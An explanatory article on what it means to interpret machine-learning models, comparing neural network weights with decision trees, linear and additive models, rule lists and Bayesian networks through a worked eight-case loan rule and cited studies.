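# Interpretability of neural network weights compared with structured models such as trees

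## What it means to interpret a trained model

Interpretability is the area of machine learning research that studies how people can understand trained models. People can read some models directly. A decision tree, for example, is a branching list of tests with an answer at the end of each branch. A neural network computes its answers from matrices of numbers, often millions or billions of them, and a single number rarely means anything on its own. This difference matters when someone finds a model making a mistake and wants to know which part of the model produced it and what to change.

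### Models and their weights

Trees and neural networks are the same kind of mathematical object. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines a model as a fixed function $f_\theta$ that turns an input $x$ into a prediction $f_\theta(x)$. The parameters $\theta$ are numbers fixed by earlier measurements, and in a neural network they are usually called *weights*. By this definition, Newton's law of gravitation is also a model, with the gravitational constant as its parameter. The paper argues that machine-learned models differ from such classical models only in size.

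Training sets a model's parameters. In supervised learning, as the philosopher Räz (2024) describes it in *ML interpretability*, training starts with examples that each pair an input with the correct output. A learning algorithm adjusts the parameters until the model's predictions come close to those outputs, according to a chosen measure of error called the loss function. The model is then judged by how well it predicts on examples not used in training.

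A decision tree sends each input through a sequence of tests ("is income above 30,000?") until it arrives at an end point, or leaf, which holds the prediction. Räz writes the function that a tree computes as

$$f(x) = \sum_i c_i \cdot I(x \in R_i)$$

Here $R_i$ is the region of inputs that reach leaf $i$, $c_i$ is the prediction stored there, and $I$ equals 1 if $x$ lies in that region and 0 otherwise. Every input falls in exactly one region, so the sum equals the prediction stored at that input's leaf. Training sets the variable and threshold for each test and the prediction at each leaf.

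A layered neural network does arithmetic where the tree has tests. Its basic part, the unit, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. In a ReLU network (the letters stand for rectified linear unit) that function returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Take a unit with weights 0.5 and −2 and a bias of 0.2. On the inputs 3 and 1 the sum is −0.3, so the unit's output, its *activation*, is 0. On the inputs 3 and 0 the sum is 1.7, and so is the activation. Units that work side by side on the same inputs form a layer, and the activations of one layer serve as inputs to the next. For a network with a single layer between input and output, the whole computation is

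$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad f(x) = v \cdot h + c$$

where each row of the matrix $W$ holds one unit's weights, $b$ holds the biases, and $v$ and $c$ combine the activations into a prediction. Deeper networks repeat the first step.

Interpreting a model requires more than access to its numbers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a researcher can know every weight of a network, compute its output for any input, and precisely alter any step of the computation, and still not understand the network.

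### A loan rule with eight cases

A very small model helps show what else interpretation involves. A lender records whether each applicant has missed a payment, has high debt, and has a guarantor, someone who promises to repay if the applicant does not. The lender refuses the loan exactly when there is no guarantor and the applicant has missed a payment or has high debt (or both). The three yes/no inputs give $2^3 = 8$ cases.

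| Missed payment | High debt | Guarantor | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | approve |
| no | no | yes | approve |
| no | yes | no | **refuse** |
| no | yes | yes | approve |
| yes | no | no | **refuse** |
| yes | no | yes | approve |
| yes | yes | no | **refuse** |
| yes | yes | yes | approve |

Three of the eight cases end in refusal, and all three lack a guarantor. A tree of three tests and a small ReLU network both compute this rule, so nobody could tell them apart by their decisions alone.

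Räz distinguishes between understanding the function a model computes (here, the table), understanding the inner workings that compute it, and using the model to understand the world. A person could understand the loan rule perfectly without knowing whether applicants with high debt really do default more often, because that is a question about borrowers.

### Lipton's distinctions

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016). Lipton complained that researchers kept calling models interpretable without saying what they meant. He divides the proposed meanings into transparency, which concerns how the model works, and explanations added after training, which may be useful without describing how the model works. Transparency can apply to the whole model, to its parts, or to the algorithm that trained it.

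A model is *simulatable* if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. The loan rule easily meets this requirement. What counts as reasonable is a matter of judgement, though Lipton thinks the limits of human cognition confine the disagreement to several orders of magnitude. He also notes that simulating a tree can mean following one case by hand or holding the whole tree in mind. A full tree with ten levels contains 1,023 tests, but any one applicant meets only ten, so only the first is easy. For this reason he denies that trees, rule lists or linear models (which predict with a weighted sum of the inputs) are interpretable by nature, and a deep enough tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

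*Decomposability* requires that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive explanation. A tree node might correspond to "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150", and a weight in a linear model to the strength of association between an input and the outcome. This condition rules out models with anonymous or heavily processed inputs, even if they are otherwise simple. Lipton also warns against trusting such interpretations too much. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or weak immunity. Räz accepts this point but considers it a matter of using a model to understand the world, since the weight still correctly describes what this model does with the vaccination input.

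*Algorithmic transparency*, in Lipton's sense, is about training. For linear models, it can be proved that training will converge to a unique solution, even on data not yet seen, but no such guarantee covered deep networks when he wrote. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) keeps his three terms but uses this one for models whose mathematical process from input to output can be examined. A ReLU network with published weights arguably meets the later definition but not Lipton's.

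These properties can conflict. Lipton observes that a linear model often needs elaborate hand-built inputs to match a deep network's accuracy, and its weights then apply to quantities that mean little to anyone. The network takes raw inputs that people recognise, but its training and intermediate steps are harder to explain.

Explanations added after training include verbal justifications, pictures of which parts of an image affected the output, and lists of similar past cases. They let developers keep an opaque model and its accuracy, but they may not describe how the model works. In one system that Lipton describes, one model chose actions in a game and a second model produced sentences explaining the strategy. The developers had trained the second model to reproduce explanations that human players gave, so its sentences could sound right whether or not they described what the first model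 did. Lipton compares this with admissions officers who have cited "leadership" or "originality" to explain decisions that in fact disguised discrimination.

### One prediction or the whole model

A *local* explanation accounts for a single prediction, while a *global* explanation accounts for the model's behaviour on all inputs. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) describes two kinds of global interpretability: simulatability, which concerns the model as a whole, and decomposability, which concerns its modules.

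The loan rule shows how an explanation of one decision can mislead someone about the rule as a whole. Suppose an applicant with a missed payment, high debt and no guarantor is refused. If we change one fact at a time, clearing the missed payment makes no difference, because the high debt still leads to refusal. Lowering the debt makes no difference either, because of the missed payment. Only adding a guarantor changes the decision. These observations are true of this applicant, but it would be wrong to conclude from them that the lender ignores payment history, since an applicant with low debt and no guarantor would be refused because of a missed payment.

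How much we can learn from one prediction about the others depends on the form of the model. Räz notes that in a linear model, the same change in an input produces the same change in the output everywhere, so if we know how the model behaves in one region, we know how it behaves in the others. A tree's behaviour in one region gives no information about its behaviour in the next. Lipton gives a more extreme example from image networks, where changing a single pixel may produce a very different map of which pixels mattered.

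### Three families of method

Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, sort research on interpretability into three threads, which overlap but have different aims.

People can understand an inherently interpretable model directly from its structure. Examples include small decision trees, linear models, and generalized additive models, which add up a separate curve for each input. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers in fields such as criminal justice and healthcare should build such models from the start, because adding explanations to a black box (a model whose workings nobody can follow) tends to prolong bad practice. An inherently interpretable model needs no separate explanation, which could be wrong about the model, but Lipton's point about size still applies.

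Post hoc methods analyze a finished model to answer the question "Why did my model make this particular decision?", as Sharkey and colleagues put it. They spread as networks grew too large to inspect. Some score each input's influence on the output, and others train a simpler *surrogate model* to imitate the original. Gambhir and colleagues use "post hoc" more broadly, for any analysis of an existing model, which would include the mechanistic work described next. The narrower use is closer to Lipton's and limits the term to explanations that don't describe the internal computation.

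Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out a network's internal computation from its weights and activations. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count an analysis as mechanistic interpretability only if it engages with the model's internals and supports causal claims through intervention. One such intervention is *ablation*, which means removing a part of the model, or fixing it at zero or its average, to see what changes. They add that showing an intervention changes a behaviour is a much weaker result than identifying the mechanism behind it.

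The criteria for success differ accordingly. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where their intermediate steps match as well. A tree for the loan rule agrees with a network for it on all eight cases, so the tree is a behaviourally faithful account of the network. But if the network weighs all three facts at once, the tree's sequence of tests misdescribes how the network reaches its decisions.

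People who write about the field do not always distinguish explaining a black box from designing an interpretable model. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) said that review papers had all failed to make this distinction.

### Whether "interpretability" names one thing

Lipton concluded that interpretability is "not a monolithic concept", and that anyone who calls a model interpretable should first define the term. Usage still varies. Of the 15 people interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), seven treated "interpretability" and "explainability" as interchangeable, and ten took interpretability to mean understanding the model itself, including its internals, regardless of the particular output. Gambhir and colleagues use interpretability to refer to a model's structure, and explainability to refer to the link between that structure and knowledge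 of the subject. By their definitions, someone who can follow the loan rule has interpreted it, but explaining it would take some knowledge of lending, such as why a guarantor lowers the lender's risk.

The philosopher Krishnan went further in 2020, arguing, as Räz reports the argument, that the word "interpretability" lacks a clear meaning and doubting that interpretability is an important problem in its own right. *Teaching and Critiquing Conceptualization and Operationalization in NLP* (2025), which describes a university course, credits Krishnan with a distinction between causal and justificatory explanations, roughly between what caused an output and what would make it right. This distinction is relevant to the loan case, where a refused applicant can learn from the rule exactly which facts led to the refusal and still have no reason to think the rule is fair.

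Räz accepts that interpretability is not one thing but argues that this does not make it unclear. Researchers regard both linear models and small trees as highly interpretable, but he finds no mathematical property that would explain both judgments, since small trees are generally neither linear nor continuous. People understand a linear model through its formula and a tree through the way it divides up the inputs. He identifies four things that make any model harder to understand: more inputs, a larger model, more complicated curves in a single variable, and more complicated interactions between variables. Because these trade off against one another, they do not give a single score. He compares interpretability to mathematical proof, where different theorems need different methods but mathematicians can still check clearly whether a given proof works. He argues that interpretability matters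 because people cannot challenge a model's predictions about them unless they know what it predicts.

The reply is persuasive for the models he examines. It is less persuasive for deep networks, which he rates poorly on all four scales and for which he offers no comparable analysis.

Others have tried to supply the missing definition, though *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) still calls the formal conditions for interpretability an open question. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model is interpretable to a given person if that person always reaches the same answer in two ways: by translating the model's output into words, and by translating the inputs into words and reasoning from them unaided. This definition makes interpretability relative to a person, and a matter of degree, since the two answers may agree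 on only some inputs.

Checking it takes eight comparisons for the loan rule. For a ten-by-ten image of black or white pixels, it would take $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, too many to carry out. Barbiero and colleagues propose checking the model on a much smaller set of concepts that together contain all the information in the input that is relevant to the task. This works only if such a set exists and each concept still refers to the same objects after being translated into the person's own terms.

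## How a decision tree is read and when it stops being readable

The loan rule fits in a tree of three tests. The first is whether the applicant has a guarantor, and an applicant who has one gets the loan. For everyone else the next test is whether they have missed a payment, and those who have are refused. The last test is debt, and the remaining applicants get the loan if their debt is low and are refused if it is high.

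| Leaf | Tests on the path | Cases | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | guarantor | 4 | approve |
| 2 | no guarantor, missed payment | 2 | refuse |
| 3 | no guarantor, no missed payment, high debt | 1 | refuse |
| 4 | no guarantor, no missed payment, low debt | 1 | approve |

Each path from the top of the tree to a leaf is a conjunction of conditions, and an applicant reaches the leaf only by meeting all of them. Any two paths separate at some test, where one requires a yes and the other a no, so the regions of the four leaves never overlap, and the case counts in the table add up to eight. With two numeric inputs, such as income and age, the regions would be rectangles.

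### Growing a tree greedily

Most tree-learning algorithms, including the widely used CART and C4.5, build a tree from the top down. At each node, the algorithm scores every candidate split, with one candidate for each yes/no input and one for each possible threshold of a numeric input. It keeps the best split and repeats the procedure on each of the two resulting groups of examples. The method is called greedy because it takes the split that looks best at each step and never reconsiders it.

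The score measures how mixed the groups are. CART uses Gini impurity, which for two outcomes is

$$G = 2p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the share of examples in the group with one of the outcomes. A group with a single outcome has impurity 0, and an even mixture has 0.5. The score of a split is the average impurity of its two groups, weighted by their sizes, and lower is better.

Suppose the training data contain each of the eight loan cases once. Three end in refusal, so the Gini impurity before any split is $2 \times \frac{3}{8} \times \frac{5}{8} \approx 0.47$. If we split on the guarantor, the four applicants who have one are all approved (impurity 0), while three of the other four are refused ($2 \times \frac{3}{4} \times \frac{1}{4} = 0.375$). The average is about 0.19. If we split on missed payments instead, two of the four applicants with a missed payment are refused (0.5), as is one of the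 four without (0.375), for an average of about 0.44. Splitting on debt gives the same average. The guarantor test goes at the top because it gives the lowest average impurity. C4.5 uses entropy, $-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$, instead, which leads to the same choice here.

Among the four applicants without a guarantor, missed payment and debt both score 0.25. The algorithm has to break the tie, perhaps by taking whichever column comes first in the data.

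Splitting stops when a group contains only one outcome, when it has too few examples, or when no split improves the score enough. Without these limits, a tree can keep growing until it fits noise in the training data. Many algorithms therefore grow a large tree and then prune it, removing branches that contribute little to accuracy.

A stopping rule can also end the process too early. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) describes a greedy method that splits only if overall accuracy rises by more than a set amount. On the loan data, the guarantor test reduces the errors from three to one, leaving the applicant with no guarantor and a clean record, whom the two-leaf tree refuses. Testing for either a missed payment or debt alone doesn't fix this error, although the two tests together would. The method therefore stops, and the lender turns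 away every applicant without a guarantor.

### Searching for the best small tree

Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, object that greedy methods give no indication of how far their trees fall short of the best possible one. Babbar and colleagues cite two comparisons that put the average gap at one to two percentage points of accuracy, and one of these found gaps as large as ten points on some datasets. Lin and colleagues' algorithm, GOSDT, instead searches for the tree $d$ that minimises

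$$R(d) = \ell(d) + \lambda H_d$$

where $\ell(d)$ is the loss on the training data (for example, the share of wrong predictions), $H_d$ is the number of leaves, and $\lambda$ is a penalty for each leaf, which the user chooses.

With $\lambda = 0.05$, the full loan tree has an objective of $0 + 4 \times 0.05 = 0.20$. The tree that tests only for a guarantor gets one case in eight wrong and has a higher objective, $0.125 + 2 \times 0.05 = 0.225$, so the full tree is better. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the objectives are 0.40 and 0.325, so the smaller tree is optimal even though it wrongly refuses the applicant with a clean record. A tree is therefore optimal only for the training data and the user's chosen trade-off between errors and leaves.

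GOSDT uses branch and bound to avoid building every possible tree. It calculates the lowest penalized error that any completion of a partly built tree could have, and if that is no better than the best tree found so far, it discards all the completions at once. Take $\lambda = 0.05$ again, with the full tree's penalized error of 0.20 as the best so far. Any tree with a finished leaf that refuses everyone without a guarantor already makes one error and needs at least two leaves, so its penalized error is at least 0.225, and the algorithm can discard it without building it. GOSDT also stores solutions to smaller problems and reuses them when the same group of examples comes up again.

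The search still takes a lot of computation, because the problem is NP-hard and the number of possible trees grows exponentially with depth. Numeric inputs add many more candidate thresholds. Some earlier programs reduced the number by ruling out thresholds between neighbouring examples with the same outcome, but Lin and colleagues built a two-input dataset on which this lowered the best achievable accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%.

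The gain in readability can be large. On the standard test problem Monk 2, *Interpretable Machine Learning* shows a CART tree with 16 leaves next to a GOSDT tree with nine. According to the same survey, the best methods for finding optimal trees in 2021 could handle thousands of examples and tens of yes/no inputs within about ten minutes. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) sped up GOSDT by using a larger, already trained model to guess which parts of the search to skip. On criminal reoffending and credit data, the resulting trees were about as accurate as those from a commercial optimal-tree program, and GOSDT generally reached that accuracy sooner.

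Babbar and colleagues found that greedy choices reduce a tree's accuracy when made near the top, but very little when made near the leaves. Their algorithm, SPLIT, searches all combinations of tests in the top levels, assuming that everything below will be greedy, and then replaces the greedy lower parts with optimal ones. On data about bicycle rentals, SPLIT took about 10 seconds and GOSDT about 1,000, with similar results on test data. SPLIT is no faster for very small trees, which both programs find in about a second.

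*A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) extends the search to deeper trees and numeric inputs. Moving a threshold slightly can change a tree's loss only by a limited amount. If one threshold does much worse than the best found so far, its neighbours can't be the best either, so the algorithm can skip them.

### Tests that do not matter

Suppose an applicant has high debt, no missed payment and no guarantor. Her path leads to leaf 3, and she is refused. The tree refuses anyone with high debt and no guarantor, whatever their payment history. Her path includes "no missed payment" only because the tree had to separate her from applicants who had missed a payment. If the lender gives her this path as the explanation for the refusal, she might reasonably but mistakenly think her good payment record counted against her.

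Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, call such a path redundant. They compare it with a *PI-explanation* (prime implicant explanation), a set of facts about the input that guarantees the prediction but would not if we removed any one of them. For this applicant, the PI-explanation is "no guarantor and high debt".

To find redundant tests, we can check the path against every path that ends in the other decision. The loan tree approves applicants who have a guarantor, and also those who have no guarantor, no missed payment and low debt. On the applicant's path, "no missed payment" is redundant because "no guarantor" already rules out the first approval path and "high debt" already rules out the second. Those two conditions must stay, because no other condition on the applicant's path rules out either approval path.

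Changing the order of the tests wouldn't solve the problem. The loan rule has two minimal reasons for refusal, "no guarantor and a missed payment" and "no guarantor and high debt", and an applicant with both problems satisfies both reasons. Since the leaves of a tree cannot overlap, no tree can give each reason its own leaf without adding a condition to at least one of them. The follow-up paper, *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022), proves that only a very restricted class of functions has trees with no redundancy. It also reports redundant paths in provably optimal sparse trees and in trees printed in textbooks.

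A path can also omit a valid reason. The path to leaf 2 does not include debt, although clearing the missed payment would not help an applicant who also has high debt.

For the 2020 paper, the researchers trained trees on 80 public datasets with ITI, a greedy learner, and Interpretable AI, a commercial program for optimal trees, whose trees they limited to a depth of six. They reported results for 30 of the datasets. On average, 46.9% of the paths in the ITI trees and 32.1% in the Interpretable AI trees were redundant. These paths covered an average of 37.7% of all possible inputs for ITI and 20.1% for Interpretable AI, with maximums of 98% and 89%. For a dataset of 1,000 German credit applicants, Interpretable AI produced a tree with 13 paths, of which 38% were redundant. On those redundant paths, an average of 29% of the conditions were unnecessary.

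A path can be longer than the shortest explanation by any amount. For example, a rule might give a yes if both facts in any one of several pairs are true. If a case fails on every pair but the last, its path may include a test of every input, even though the two facts in the last pair are enough to explain the answer.

Izza and colleagues conclude that trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. A redundant path is still a correct account of the tests the model carried out, and its conditions guarantee the prediction. But the applicant with high debt might easily assume, wrongly, that every condition was necessary.

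### What makes a tree unreadable

Greater depth makes individual decisions longer to follow, and more leaves make the whole tree harder to understand. ITI produced a tree with 46 levels, 2,428 tests and 2,429 leaves for a dataset of printed letters.

Part of the growth comes from repetition. In the rule about pairs of facts, a case can fail on the first pair because the first fact is false or because only the second is. Either way, the tree still has to check the remaining pairs, so it needs two copies of the same subtree. Two pairs take six tests, three take 14, and ten take 2,046 if the tree continues in this way. A person could write the rule for ten pairs in one line, but someone reading the tree would have to notice that hundreds of its branches are copies of each other.

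Trees can also change a great deal when the data change slightly. In the loan data, missed payment and debt tied for second place. Suppose we add one more refused applicant, with high debt, no missed payment and no guarantor. Debt now scores 0.20 and missed payment about 0.27, so debt becomes the second test. The new tree makes the same decision in all eight cases, but all three kinds of refused applicant now have a different path. The irrelevant test has also moved, so an applicant with a missed payment, low debt and no guarantor now has "low debt" on the path to refusal.

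On real data, there may be many trees of nearly equal quality. Researchers call the set of models whose cost is close to the minimum the *Rashomon set*. For data on home equity credit lines, a version of SPLIT that finds such sets returned 542 trees with at most five levels of tests, and 528 of them had a cost within 0.01 of the best possible. Anyone who reads just one of these trees may mistake an arbitrary choice of tests for a fact about borrowers. Some researchers therefore measure how important an input is across the whole set. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) lists near-optimal trees by limiting the cost of each side of a split to the total allowed cost minus the cost of the split and the lowest possible cost of the other side. Having many good trees also lets people choose one whose tests make sense to them. Forests and boosted trees are more stable because they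 combine the predictions of many trees, but they no longer have a single path to read.

Finally, a tree is only as readable as its inputs. A reader can understand the test "has a guarantor" on its own, but learns almost nothing about what is in a photograph from "pixel 412 is brighter than 0.6". A tree that classifies images by testing single pixels also needs a great many tests, because no single pixel is enough to identify what the picture shows.

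### How tree size affects people

The most detailed experiment on these questions is by Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*. They showed people trees that sort animals into classes such as mammals and birds, a subject they chose because everyone would know it. The trees that tested the effect of size had 3 to 11 leaves. Of the 69 participants, 52 completed the whole survey: 26 students, 19 data-mining experts and 7 other computing specialists. The order of the questions varied between participants so that practice would not favour some questions over others.

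| Task | Average time per answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 17.8 s | 97.6% |
| Say which facts must change, must stay or don't matter for a different class | 27.3 s | 87.7% |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a statement | 15.9 s | 96.0% |
| Find an unusual property within a class | 25.9 s | 72.8% |

Nearly everyone found it easy to follow a path, but working out which facts mattered was harder. Experts got this right 96% of the time and students 83%. The gap was wider when they looked for unusual properties, with experts right 89% of the time and students 64%. Tests that use only experts may therefore make trees look more readable than they are for most people.

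How far down the tree people had to look for the answer affected their performance most. In the classification task, looking further down significantly increased the time taken in 13 of 18 comparisons and the rated difficulty in 16 of 18. It had no effect on accuracy in that task, and the drop in accuracy in the other tasks was not statistically significant. Extra leaves also slowed people down, but mainly on nontrivial questions.

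When participants rated whole trees, the number of leaves mattered most. Its correlation with average rated difficulty was 0.97, compared with 0.57 for depth. Over 90% found a tree with four leaves easier to understand than one with ten. Babbar and colleagues report a consistent finding from a 2018 study by Zhou and colleagues, in which people preferred deep trees to shallow ones with the same number of leaves. Most cases in a deep tree may still end near the top. The loan tree has three levels, but half the cases end after one test, and the average case takes 1.75 tests.

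Piltaver and colleagues also replaced the names of a tree's inputs and classes with meaningless ones, leaving its structure unchanged. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants favoured the tree with meaningful names by an average of 1.54, not far below the 1.92 by which they favoured a tree with four leaves over one with ten. This suggests that the problem with pixels as inputs is partly separate from the size of the tree.

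The researchers warn against applying their results to large trees, because participants rated none of the trees in the study as difficult on average. In an earlier experiment by Huysmans and colleagues, business students with no experience of such models answered more slowly, less accurately and less confidently when the models were larger. Trees also did worse in that experiment than decision tables, which list combinations of conditions much like the table of eight loan cases.

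Another approach is to choose trees by how well people understand them. *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension* describes experiments in which people used trees to identify patients who needed further tests for cancer. The researchers used the results to train a model that predicts how well people will understand a tree, then used that model to select trees for a second task, about Crohn's disease. Both understanding and classification improved.

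### Whether large trees are as opaque as networks

Nobody could memorise the letter tree's 2,428 tests, and Lipton's point that a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact network seems to apply. Critics of the idea that trees are interpretable add that accurate trees for difficult tasks, such as image recognition, are always large. On this view, small trees are readable because they are small, and a small enough network would be readable too.

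One reply is that large trees are often unnecessary. On a dataset of bank customers, Izza and colleagues' greedy tree had 1,467 nodes and an accuracy of 86%, while the tree limited to six levels had 113 nodes and an accuracy of 88%. On the letter data, however, the large tree had an accuracy of 68% and the small one, with 127 nodes, only 58%.

As Lipton observed, we can still follow a single case through a large tree. Classifying a letter takes at most 46 of the 2,428 tests, each of which refers to a known input, and someone who disputes the result can find the leaf that produced it. Computers can also remove the redundant tests exactly. In the 2020 experiments, this took an average of 0.29 seconds per ITI tree and never more than 5.4 seconds.

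An exact explanation may still be too long to be useful. Only 6% of the paths in the letter tree were redundant, so removing unnecessary tests hardly shortens its explanations, and with 2,429 leaves the average path must have at least 11 tests. Critics correctly say that people can't understand such a tree as a whole, but they shouldn't equate it with a network of similar size, because anyone can trace each of the tree's decisions through a short sequence of explicit tests. Tracing a decision helps less when the tests don't refer to anything a person recognises, as with most tests in a tree built on pixels.

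## Linear, additive, rule-based and graphical models, and ensembles of trees

People can also read several kinds of model besides trees. These kinds differ in what a person reads and in what makes a model unreadable.

### Linear models and point scores

A linear model scores each case with a weighted sum of its inputs, and statisticians call the weights coefficients:

$$s(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_p x_p$$

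We classify a case by comparing its score with a threshold. The loan rule fits this form. An applicant gets one point for a missed payment, one point for high debt and minus two points for a guarantor, and the lender refuses anyone whose total is at least one. An applicant with both problems and a guarantor scores 0 and gets the loan. Without the guarantor, the score is 2 and the lender refuses. These scores give the same decision as the rule in all eight cases.

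Each coefficient is the change in the score when one input rises by one and the others stay the same. Here a reader can quickly see that a guarantor cancels out both problems, which takes longer to work out from the tree. Doctors have used point scores like this for decades. Rudin describes one that predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. It has five yes/no items, each worth plus or minus one point, and totals from −1 to 4 correspond to risks from 11.9% to 95.3%. An algorithm chose the items and the points. Rounding the coefficients of an ordinary linear model is easier but tends to give less accurate scores.

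Correlated inputs make coefficients misleading. Suppose the lender records each applicant's total debt $d$ and monthly repayments $r$, and repayments are always a tenth of the debt. Then the scores $d$, $10r$ and $3d - 20r$ are equal for every applicant, and no amount of such data can distinguish between them. Yet someone reading the last score would conclude that high repayments count in an applicant's favour. If the two inputs are almost perfectly correlated, the data determine one set of coefficients, but adding a few applicants can change the coefficients a lot while hardly changing the predictions.

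Long formulas are also hard to interpret. The lasso shortens a linear formula by penalizing the size of its coefficients, which sets many of them to zero. On the 137 numeric prediction tasks in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, the lasso produced much shorter formulas than ordinary linear regression, with no significant difference in accuracy. Adding squares and products of the inputs improved accuracy but made the formulas longer and harder to follow.

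### Additive models

In a linear model, each extra year of age changes the score by the same amount. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, says she knows of no criminal justice or healthcare model for which that would be appropriate. The risk of reoffending, for example, should fall with age and then level off. A *generalized additive model* (GAM) allows this by replacing each coefficient with a curve:

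$$s(x) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$$

We can plot each curve separately, read one height from each plot for a given applicant, and add the heights to get the score. For a yes/no outcome, a fixed S-shaped function turns the score into a probability. If the income curve falls steeply up to 30,000 and is flat after that, income above 30,000 doesn't change any applicant's score.

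This works because each curve depends on only one input, which also means that an additive model leaves out *interactions*, where the effect of one input depends on another. Suppose the lender wants to refuse applications whose stated job status conflicts with the tax record. Let $c$ be the baseline score, $a$ the amount added if the form lists "self-employed", and $b$ the amount added if the tax record does. Refusing both kinds of mismatch requires $c + a > 0$ and $c + b > 0$, so $2c + a + b > 0$. Approving both kinds of match requires $c \le 0$ and $c + a + b \le 0$, so $2c + a + b \le 0$, which contradicts the first condition.

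The usual remedy is to add terms $f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$ for pairs of inputs, giving a model called a GA²M. We can draw each term as a heat map. The *explainable boosting machine* (EBM) is a widely used GA²M. Its training algorithm cycles through the inputs many times, adding a small correction to one input's curve at each step.

Thirty inputs form 435 pairs, so most methods keep only the most useful ones. Even those may be hard to read. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the heat maps learned by EBMs and similar models have such irregular contours and sharp local changes that practitioners cannot check them against their knowledge of the subject. Koike's alternative restricts every pairwise term to a single smooth bump. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as standard GAMs and nearly as accurate as GA²Ms.

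Curves can also have bends that no data support. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, plotted the training examples alongside the curves of their own additive model. In a model of concrete strength, the curve for one ingredient, superplasticizer, had pronounced bends in a range with no examples. A reader who saw only the curve might mistake those bends for facts about concrete. Readers also need to know the software's convention for dividing an effect between plots, because we can add any curve in income to the heat map for income and age, subtract the same curve from the income plot, and leave every prediction unchanged.

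### Rule lists

A rule list is a series of if-then rules, and the first one that applies decides the case. The loan rule needs three rules and a default:

1. If the applicant has a guarantor, approve.
2. Otherwise, if the applicant has missed a payment, refuse.
3. Otherwise, if the applicant has high debt, refuse.
4. Otherwise, approve.

The order of the rules matters. If we swap the first two, the lender refuses everyone who has missed a payment, and two of the eight decisions change. Rule 3 is also false on its own, because applicants with high debt and a guarantor get the loan. In full, it applies to applicants with no guarantor, no missed payment and high debt, the same three conditions that lead to leaf 3 of the tree. In a list of 20 rules, the last one applies only to cases that fail the conditions of the 19 before it, so rules late in a long list are hard to understand without reading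 the earlier ones.

An unordered set of rules avoids this. The lender could write "refuse if there is no guarantor and a missed payment" and "refuse if there is no guarantor and high debt", and approve everyone else. Each rule is true by itself, and an applicant with no guarantor, a missed payment and high debt meets both. These are the two minimal reasons for refusal that no tree could place in separate leaves. But if a set contains rules for both approval and refusal, the lender needs a way to settle conflicts, and a fixed order of priority would turn the set back into a list.

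Rudin's best-known example is a rule list that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. All three rules give the same prediction, so their order doesn't matter. CORELS, the algorithm that produced the list, minimizes the share of errors plus a penalty for each rule, much as GOSDT does for trees. It found the optimal list in less than a minute.

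### Bayesian networks and causal graphs

A *Bayesian network* is a graph in which each node is a variable and arrows run into it from the variables it directly depends on. A standard example has five nodes. The season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. Each node has a table of probabilities for every combination of values of its parents, the nodes with arrows leading into it. Multiplying the relevant entries gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

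$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_i P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

If every variable has two values, the five tables need 11 numbers, while listing the probability of every combination would take 31. The missing arrows account for the difference, and they are also informative to a reader. There is no arrow from season to slipperiness, so once we know whether the pavement is wet, also knowing the season doesn't help us predict whether it is slippery.

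In a causal graph, the arrows also describe what would happen if someone intervened. Switching on the sprinkler wets the pavement but does not change the season. A good fit to the data alone does not justify reading arrows this way. If the graph contains only rain and wet pavement, an arrow in either direction fits any set of observations equally well, since $P(r)P(w \mid r) = P(w)P(r \mid w)$. Large graphs with many arrows into each node are also hard to follow, because the tables grow exponentially with the number of parents.

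### How much the labels contribute

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that such graphs look readable mostly because of their labels. The calculations do not use the words "rain" and "sprinkler". The same graph could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. With random strings as labels, it would make the same predictions but look much less interpretable.

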